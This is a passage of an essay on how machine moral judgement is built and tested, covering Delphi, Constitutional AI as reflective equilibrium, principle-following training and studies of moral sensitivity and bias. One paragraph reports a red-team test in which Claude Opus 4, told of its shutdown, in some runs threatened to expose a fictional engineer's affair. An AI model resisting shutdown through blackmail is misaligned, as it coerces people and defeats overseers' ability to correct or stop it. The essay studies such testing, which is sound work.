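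Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8 per cent of the cases that its developers had held back from training. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, reached 79.5 per cent without any examples to follow. Delphi was trained on other cases from the same collection, and part of its lead may come from having learned what kind of answer the collection contains. GPT-3, an older model, improved from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when the researchers included some examples in its instructions.

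These scores also depend on which mistakes count. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), an earlier version of Delphi scored 80.4 per cent at sorting acts into good, bad and discretionary (up to the individual), and 94.5 per cent when good and discretionary acts formed a single category. So most of its errors were about whether an act was good or merely optional. That distinction matters little if the aim is to stop a machine from doing something terrible, but moral philosophers care a great deal about it, for example when they ask whether giving to charity is a duty.

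Visitors to Delphi's public website soon got it to produce racist and sexist answers, and even answers in favour of genocide, according to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Its answers also treated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, but $15 billion as wasteful. Other answers reflected little knowledge of some cultures. One described eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

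To measure bias in Delphi, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected about 105 of them (1.3 per cent). When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", it rejected only about 16 (0.2 per cent). Some of the original rejections may therefore reflect the fact that many poor people cannot exercise their rights. The remaining rejections are harder to excuse because they imply that some groups, such as homeless people, should not have certain rights.

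### From what people think to what is right

Delphi's developers describe it as predicting what people would say, without claiming that those people are right. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* quotes their warning that neither the model nor its public demonstration is meant to give moral advice. But Delphi outputs "it's wrong" rather than "most of the people we asked would call this wrong", so a user who wants to know what to do will naturally take the output as a verdict.

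The problem becomes more pressing when other systems act on the predictions. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for a story-writing program. This use is fairly harmless, and readers rated the resulting stories as more considerate. But it turns a description of what crowdworkers approve of into a standard for what the program should write. That may be justified if the crowdworkers' opinions are good, but the accuracy score doesn't measure whether they are.

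*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the first Delphi paper, questions whether the collection describes moral opinion well. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk when allergic to soy is "it's bad", which sounds like medical advice, and its answer to drinking coffee as a Mormon is "you shouldn't", which reports a religious rule. The response also questions whether anyone could define a representative sample of moral situations. Jiang and colleagues defend mixing these kinds of judgment by citing research according to which no coherent line separates moral norms from social conventions. Even if there is no such line, a user may need to know whether an act is called bad because it would injure him or because it would offend his church.

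Jiang and colleagues, who developed Delphi, trace their approach to a 1951 paper in which Rawls proposed finding patterns in many people's moral judgements. But Rawls wanted considered judgements, while Delphi's developers used crowdworkers' judgements without revising them. They also cite evidence that intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups, though stable judgements can still be false.

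Delphi's developers agree that such judgements need correcting, and tried two ways of correcting them. One was to build a version called Delphi+, for which they collected questions that Delphi had answered badly on the public website and paid people to judge them. This reduced the share of rights that the system rejected from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. But the developers had to rely on their own moral judgements to decide which answers were bad.

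The other version combines Delphi with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as a rule against killing. Given "mass genocide for greater good", it breaks the description into parts, collects Delphi's judgements on them and the implications of the rules, and looks for the verdict with the fewest conflicts. Its accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on provocative questions and fell by 2 per cent on ordinary ones. The rules can override a bad judgement, but the system cannot revise a rule to fit a judgement, however firm. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi itself does not complete the process of reflective equilibrium.

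### How present language models acquire moral dispositions

Large language models now in general use answer moral questions and refuse some requests, although nobody trains them only on moral verdicts. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) describes the main training stages that produce this behavior.

Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, from which it picks up facts, ways of arguing and many moral opinions, including bad ones. Next, they train it on a smaller set of good answers that people have chosen or written. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The rankings probably reflect moral intuitions, but a person may also prefer an answer because it is clear or polite, and the ranking does not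 record the reason.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added written principles to this process. In its Constitutional AI method, the model drafts an answer, criticises it using a document called a constitution, and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers. Another model then uses the constitution to compare answers, replacing some of the human raters. Brophy's examples of principles include "Promote human flourishing" and a ban on giving instructions for wrongdoing. Anthropic drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

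This method still relies on intuitions, even with written principles. A model that has to promote human flourishing must judge which lives are flourishing, and the constitution cannot define this for every case, so the model has to use what it learned from people's writing and rankings. The constitution makes the developers' aims easier to inspect, but the model also depends on judgements that nobody has listed.

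### Whether this is reflective equilibrium

Brophy argues that this process resembles wide reflective equilibrium, and the table gives his main comparisons.

| Reflective equilibrium | Counterpart in training a model |
|---|---|
| Initial judgements | The unfiltered text, with its biases and contradictions |
| Considered judgements | Selected examples and people's rankings of answers |
| Principles | The constitution, and the model's settled patterns of response |
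| Background theories | Ethical theories, law, science, and again the constitution |
| Mutual adjustment | Repeated rounds of training, testing and correction |

The first two rows match fairly well, since developers start with a large body of unreliable opinion and select from it. But Rawls selects judgements by how someone arrived at them, whereas developers largely keep the answers that show the behaviour they want. Brophy accepts that developers usually aim for safe behaviour rather than justified moral belief.

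The constitution is harder to classify. Brophy lists it among both the principles and the background theories, and he counts early drafts of it as considered judgements. This matters because background theories need independent support, which a constitution cannot give itself. Brophy notes that, for the model, the constitution is a set of instructions rather than a verified theory.

The comparison is weakest on mutual adjustment. When Ruth's principle about voluntary bargains conflicted with her judgement about selling kidneys, she could change either. In Constitutional AI as Brophy describes it, the model changes its answer to fit the constitution, and the constitution stays the same. He thinks conflicts over particular cases should lead developers to revise the principles too.

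Brophy also compares mutual adjustment with red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In one test, Anthropic told its model Claude Opus 4 that it would soon be shut down, and in some runs the model threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to prevent this. Brophy treats the result like a counterexample to a theory, but a counterexample raises the question of whether to give up the principle or the verdict. Nobody doubted that blackmail was wrong, so the test showed only that the model's behaviour did not fit a principle everyone still accepted. The result would have been more like a counterexample if the model had followed the constitution exactly and the testers had been appalled by what it did.

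Brophy argues that "designers, not the model, perform genuine reflective critique". That seems right about the process he describes. A model may criticise its own draft, but the developers choose the principles, decide which answers count as failures and settle what to change. If anyone reaches reflective equilibrium, the developers do. Brophy denies that the model does so on the grounds that it lacks consciousness and real understanding. That claim is disputed, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Even a model that understood everything would not be doing what Ruth does if it had no power to change the principles.

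Brophy suggests giving models a larger part. Developers could have a model revisit its old verdicts as new cases arise, or have several models argue from different moral theories. He calls these ideas preliminary. He hopes that following the method would make the results better justified as well as safer. It might, since a good process catches some mistakes. But even if a company brought its constitution and its model's answers into perfect agreement, both might still be wrong.

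### Training models to reason from new principles

A fixed constitution may not fit every use, because a principle suited to a children's tutor may not suit a medical assistant. Developers can put new principles in a model's instructions, but the model may follow them poorly. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model score its own draft from 1 to 5 on each principle and rewrite the draft if any score fell below 3. This required no further training. The paper found that models are better at spotting breaches of a principle than at avoiding them in a first draft.

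Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, then trained five models to do this kind of checking routinely. They drew on 125 principles that people had proposed for AI systems, and gave the models a different random selection each time so that no model could succeed by learning one fixed list. The models first learned the format from examples written mostly by a larger model. After that, the researchers rewarded them when a judge model preferred the revised answer to the draft. A separate comparison with the original model's answer discouraged them from writing bad drafts that would be easy to improve.

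Bell and colleagues tested the trained models on principles that had not appeared in training. In 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the judge preferred their answers to those of models that only had the principles in their instructions. When the other models were told to check and revise their drafts, the range was 66.8 to 86.9 per cent. The trained models also did better with professional standards from medicine and finance. The researchers left out law because they had difficulty validating their judge in that field.

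This is good evidence that training can improve how a model applies principles it was not trained on. But the held-out principles came from the same sources as the training ones, and some had little to do with ethics. Typical principles in the collection ask for friendly answers or for information suited to the reader's age. Following such a principle is very different from deciding whether a bystander may turn a trolley. The judge also assessed only how well an answer followed the principles, not whether the principles were good.

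A model that applied any principle perfectly would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so Bell and colleagues also gave the trained models explicitly harmful principles. The new training did not appear to weaken the models' existing safeguards. A person may refuse to follow a monstrous principle because she sees what it would lead to and concludes that it is false, but a model may refuse only because its earlier training taught it to refuse requests of that kind. If so, it might also reject a sound principle that resembled a harmful one.

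## Testing which moral features a machine responds to

Ethan visits a couple who want to adopt a rescue cat. Boxes and bags cover the floor, a train goes by outside, and three thin children in worn clothes try to hug him. He tells the shelter that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone else. What should he do next? Someone who thinks only about the cat may say he has done enough. If the story instead began, "Ethan suspects that a couple are neglecting their children," most people, and probably most language models, would find the question much easier, because the writer has already identified the problem for them.

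The first version is shortened from a case in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), which argues that most tests of models' moral abilities use cases like the second. Writers of such cases leave out irrelevant details, choose words such as "steal" and "lie" that signal what is at stake, and end with a question that forces a choice. Readers also expect whatever a writer mentions to matter. A correct verdict on such a case is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify what matters on its own.

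*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' answers. It found only one paper that gave models raw information from which they had to extract the moral details themselves, and only three that tested whether models could tell when they needed to know more.

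Matching people's verdicts also means reproducing their mistakes, a drawback that applies to Delphi too. Kilov and colleagues compare it to predicting how people answer maths questions. A perfect predictor would repeat the common mistake of thinking that multiplying a number always makes it larger.

### Ready-made and cluttered cases

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models and lay people read short cases and listed up to five morally relevant features of each. They divided 100 points among the features by importance, explained why each mattered, recommended an action, and identified what other information would help. The researchers chose the best lay answer to each case as the human standard. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people compared answers in pairs and said which was better at each task.

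The first experiment used 12 published cases, including Heinz and the overpriced drug. Four of the six models picked out morally relevant features significantly better than laypeople did, and no model did significantly worse at any of the five tasks. The advantages were modest. According to the researchers' statistical model of the comparisons, GPT-4o's list of features would beat the lay one about 58 per cent of the time.

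The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details added. In one case, a man must decide whether to honour his dying grandmother's request to switch off her life support, and the text mentions that she has blue hair and that the day is cold. This time three models did significantly worse than the lay answers at picking out morally relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of winning a comparison fell from 53 to 41 per cent, and DeepSeek's from 54 to 47. The other three models did about as well as the lay answers. No model differed significantly from the lay answers in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

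Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy cases may make models look more competent than they are. This is plausible, but the tests differed in more than clutter. The published cases may have been in the models' training data, the lay answers came from a new set of people, and most of the judges lived in Britain rather than North America. A better test would give the same models tidy and cluttered versions of the same cases.

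The judges' choices were also a rough measure. In the second experiment, an average of 73 per cent of the judges who made the same comparison agreed with the majority. If eight or nine people choose at random, the majority averages about 64 per cent, so the judges agreed only somewhat more than chance would predict.

Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and their answers did no better than lay people's on any task. This fits the other evidence against a general advantage for philosophers, although the lay judges may not have recognised better philosophical answers.

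### Irrelevant texts before a moral question

An invariance test checks that a system's answer stays the same when only morally irrelevant details change. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues published such a test in February 2026 in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They placed 30 short texts and 30 images before moral questions, a third pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. In one unpleasant text, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a train station. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party.

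In the main test, the text came first, then the word "Later", then a situation with two possible actions. Some of these choices were easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose the action that follows a common moral rule, ignoring any probability it gave to other outputs:

probability of following the rule ÷ (probability of following it + probability of breaking it)

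If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to helping and 0.2 to ignoring, its score is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75 per cent. The table shows average scores for the easy choices.

| Model | No text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

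Shaw and colleagues report that unpleasant texts lowered Llama's score by over 30 points on average, though the averages in the table show a drop of 29.7 points. Neutral texts alone lowered it by about 20 points, so most of the effect seems to come from adding any text at all. The effect of unpleasantness is clearer in Qwen, whose score fell by 12 points with unpleasant texts but did not fall with neutral ones.

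GPT-4.1 lost only one point on the easy choices, and on the hard ones its score after each text did not differ significantly from its score without one. But when the researchers asked whether everyday acts were wrong, the average probability it gave to "It's wrong" rose from 29.0 to 35.5 per cent after neutral texts, even though a story about brushing one's hair, for example, gives little reason to condemn other people. The probability rose less after unpleasant texts.

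The emotional tone of a text did not always have the expected effect either. Shaw and colleagues also asked models to judge people who described personal conflicts on Reddit. When it read no text first, Qwen gave an average probability of 48.5 per cent to the verdict that only the writer was to blame. This fell to 12.4 per cent after unpleasant texts, so the model became more lenient on this measure. It also fell to between 22 and 24 per cent after pleasant and neutral texts. Images generally had much weaker effects than texts.

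Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting them reason first reduced the effects but did not remove them, and one of Qwen's chains of reasoning suggests why. In it, Qwen considered how an earlier experience with a messy roommate might affect the user's mood and so the user's decision. The question was "Which of the following would you do?", and the text had just described what "you" went through. The model may therefore have been predicting what an irritated person would do rather than working out what is right. If so, the text was relevant to the question as the model interpreted it.

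Shaw and colleagues took inspiration from experiments in which smells and noise seemed to affect people's moral behaviour. But similar experiments on disgust have replicated poorly, so a small model that drops 30 points may be much less stable than people are, rather than reproducing a human weakness.

### Comparing lists of moral features

In July 2026, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They had a model write 1,000 cases that covered a wide range of moral concerns, in settings from family life to the treatment of outsiders. Eight models released between February and April 2026 then listed the morally relevant features of each case, in a clean version and five noisy ones. Three noisy versions began with one of Shaw's pleasant, neutral or unpleasant texts, one added details to the case, and one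 placed the case after an unrelated conversation.

To compare two lists, the researchers used a program that converts each feature into a vector of 4,096 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. They scored each pair of features by how closely their vectors pointed in the same direction, with a maximum score of 1. They gave each feature on one list the score of its best match on the other, then averaged these scores. They repeated this starting from the other list, because one list might contain everything on the other and more.

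As a baseline, they also compared each model's answers to unrelated cases. These scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across models. For the eight models, lists for clean and noisy versions of the same case averaged between about 0.80 and 0.86, well above the baseline. A much smaller model scored at or below the baseline in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

The number of features changed more often than their content, and differed significantly from the clean version in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues think the noise mostly affected how finely models divided the same moral content. For instance, one list might mention "unfair unpaid work" and another "unpaid work" and "pressure on women". But they accept that some of the changes in number may reflect moral differences that their measure is too coarse to detect.

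This is a serious possibility, because averaging can hide the loss of a crucial feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of Ethan's visit, and its list for a noisy version is identical except that it omits the possible neglect of the children. Matching each original feature to the nearest one in the noisy list gives nine scores of 1. If the omitted feature's nearest match scores 0.6, the average is (9 × 1 + 0.6) ÷ 10, or 0.96. Matching the noisy list to the original gives an average of 1. The floor is also a low standard, because exceeding it shows only that two lists are more alike than lists for unrelated cases. A comparison with two lists that the same model produced for the same clean case would be more demanding.

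### Why the two results differ

The distracting texts cannot explain the difference, because the July study used Shaw's own texts. The models probably explain part of it, since some are affected much less than others. In the February study, the same texts and questions lowered Llama's score by about 30 points and GPT-4.1's by one. The July models were newer and reasoned at length before answering, and such reasoning also reduced the effects in Shaw's tests. But larger models are not reliably less sensitive, since some in Shaw's study were more sensitive to the texts than smaller ones in the same family.

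The tasks also differed. Shaw's main test required a model to say what it would do, with almost no room to reason. The July test required the model to list the moral features "in the following story", wording that instructs it to treat whatever came before as separate. Similarly, someone in a bad mood may correctly list the reasons for helping a stranger and still not help.

The measures also detect different changes. Measuring probability can detect a shift of one point even if the model would almost always make the same choice. Comparing lists of features can't detect a change in how much weight each feature gets if the features themselves stay the same. Both results could therefore hold for a single model. It might name the victim's injuries whether or not it has read about the drunk man at the station, but be less likely to help after reading about him.

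We can't tell from these studies how much each difference contributed, because they had no models in common. The obvious next step is to give Shaw's choices to the July models and the list-making task to Llama and Qwen. Until then, the July result shows that newer models describe the considerations in a case fairly steadily when asked, but not that they make steadier moral choices.

### Biases towards inaction and towards "no"

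Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested choices directly in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In the first study described in their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, models and 285 Americans considered 22 dilemmas. When a dilemma set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people did.

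In a second study, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Suppose someone asks whether Ana should report a colleague for fraud. A model that favours inaction answers "no", but answers "yes" if asked whether Ana should keep quiet. A model biased towards "no" answers "no" to both questions, so its advice depends on how the person phrases the question. GPT-4o was an exception in the preprint, and people did not show this bias.

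Cheung and colleagues found both biases in the models again in a third study, which used 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the human participants showed neither bias there. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning, the later stages of training, and concluded that fine-tuning probably produced the biases. If so, training that makes a model generally more helpful or cautious can also distort its moral advice.

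The bias towards "no" is better evidence of error than the bias towards inaction. Someone who agrees with Foot about killing and letting die may think the models are right to favour inaction in some dilemmas. But no moral theory says that Ana should neither report her colleague nor refrain from reporting him. The test for a bias towards "no" therefore needs no moral assumptions, only the logical point that the two questions are about the same choice.

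Most irrelevant details are harder to identify. Xu, Zhu and Yan changed protected attributes, such as a person's race or sex, in four dilemmas and ran 50,400 trials with nine models. They found significant biases in all nine models, though the direction depended on the model and the dilemma. Race should clearly make no difference to whom a model rescues first. But a model would miss something important if it ignored a disability that prevents someone from escaping alone.

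### What an invariance test can miss

A model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. One trained on the verdicts of Huck Finn's neighbours could call Jim's escape theft every time, even when irrelevant details such as the weather change. An invariance test is easy to run on 1,000 cases because it does not need a list of right answers, but without such a list it cannot show that the stable answers are right, which is the calibration problem again.

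Kilov and colleagues add that a model could score as stable by giving vague, all-purpose answers. Their floor offers some protection, because a model that wrote "harm, fairness and loyalty" about every case would also give similar answers to unrelated cases, which would raise its floor to the level of its score. The floor does not protect against specific answers that are consistently wrong. The researchers rely on earlier evidence that models do well on clean cases, and recommend checking the quality of some answers on the same cases.

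Someone must also decide beforehand which details are irrelevant. In one of the 1,000 cases, Anika's family divides up the care of elderly relatives in a yearly ritual, and she wants to hire an agency instead. She thinks the ritual pressures the same women into unpaid work. The noisy version adds that Anika is a nurse, and that she hears a spoon tap a glass and "a soft sigh from her mother". Two experts checked a sample of 30 noisy cases and almost always agreed that the additions were irrelevant.

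I am not sure that these details are irrelevant. A nurse may know better than her father what an agency can provide, and her relatives may expect more of her because of her job. Her mother's sigh could mean that she is one of the women who feel pressured. Joan, who noticed the uncomfortable passenger on the subway, might well notice the sigh too. If a model added it to its list of features, the test would count this as a small loss of stability. Shaw and colleagues concede that irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. Experts can agree about the clearest examples, such as the tapping spoon, but a test restricted to those would leave out the details that take the most skill to judge.

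Even a model that names the right features may not act on them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that nearly all the moral explanations given by 13 models used the language of the highest stages in Kohlberg's theory. In some models, the justifications did not match the chosen actions. The paper suggests that models have learned to sound morally mature without the reasoning that normally goes with it, but it offers this as an interpretation of correlations, not a proven cause.

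All these tests also tell the model that the question is a moral one, or make it obvious. To test whether a model notices moral problems unprompted, researchers could give it a set of office notes, a few of which contain signs that a manager is bullying someone, and ask it to turn them into a cheerful newsletter. They would also have to include harmless sets of notes to catch false alarms.

### Proposals for better tests

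Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it produces them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Silas, who stops a fight because of a fetish about pain, performs well but is not competent.

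The distinction matters in practice because a model that is right for the wrong reasons may fail when the situation changes. According to UAB, the university of one of the researchers, the researchers think competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. They recommend both adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. An adversarial test of Delphi's answers about bears might keep the child in danger but describe the danger in unfamiliar words, to see whether the verdict changes. A confirmatory test might remove the danger and check that the verdict changes as it should.

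Tests of the second kind make up for a weakness of invariance tests, which a model can pass by never changing its answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) includes such a test in one of its four measures for agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks. As the stakes rise along a single scale, an agent's verdict should change at most once. For example, an agent may keep a promise when breaking it would save someone £10 and break it when that would save a life, but it should not break the promise to save £100 and keep it when £1,000 is at stake. The other measures check that verdicts stay the same under superficial changes, are not close to random, and never favour an option that is worse than another permitted one.

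The paper also found that changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, could change the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. A test result may therefore hold only for the model under the particular settings and instructions used.

Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to give models unfiltered information instead of curated cases, and to assess the quality of a model's reasoning instead of the accuracy of its verdicts. They would also judge answers by their consistency and reasonableness, not against a single right answer, since reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. This is fairer to a model that takes a defensible minority view. But somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable, and that person could be mistaken, as Jonathan Edwards was in thinking his view of hell reasonable.

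*MoReBench* (Chiu, 2026) evaluates a model's reasoning steps as well as its conclusion, and reports that models favour certain moral theories, including Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. But the written steps may be a poor guide to what produced the answer, as the mismatch between justifications and actions suggests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally against inferring a human-like capacity from human-like performance.

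### Whether a test would detect a change of view

DesAutels's framework shifts pose a harder problem for these tests, because a person can reorganise her whole view of a situation without any change in the facts. None of these studies tested a model for such a shift, so what follows is an inference from how the tests work.

Suppose a model reads about Mia and Tom twice, once after a conversation about contracts and once after a conversation about friendship. Both times it lists the agreement, the missed turns, the father's illness and Tom's silence. The lists would be almost identical, and the July test would give the model a very high score. But the model might treat the illness as a possible excuse for breaking the agreement the first time, and as the main reason to help the second time. A test of verdicts could also miss this difference, since both views can lead to the same advice.

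The questions in the 2025 experiments would be more informative because they were about how important each feature was and why. If the model gave the illness 10 points as an excuse after one conversation and 50 as a need after the other, that would be some evidence of a switch. Researchers could also shift the opening conversation gradually toward friendship and see whether the model's reasons changed all at once. Even a sudden change would not prove that the model had two incompatible ways of organising the case, since a gradual change of weights also produced a sudden change in the toy model of Mia's prototypes.

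If a test did detect such a switch, the switch would not necessarily be a failure. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example would have failed an invariance test by coming to see her son's wife more fairly.
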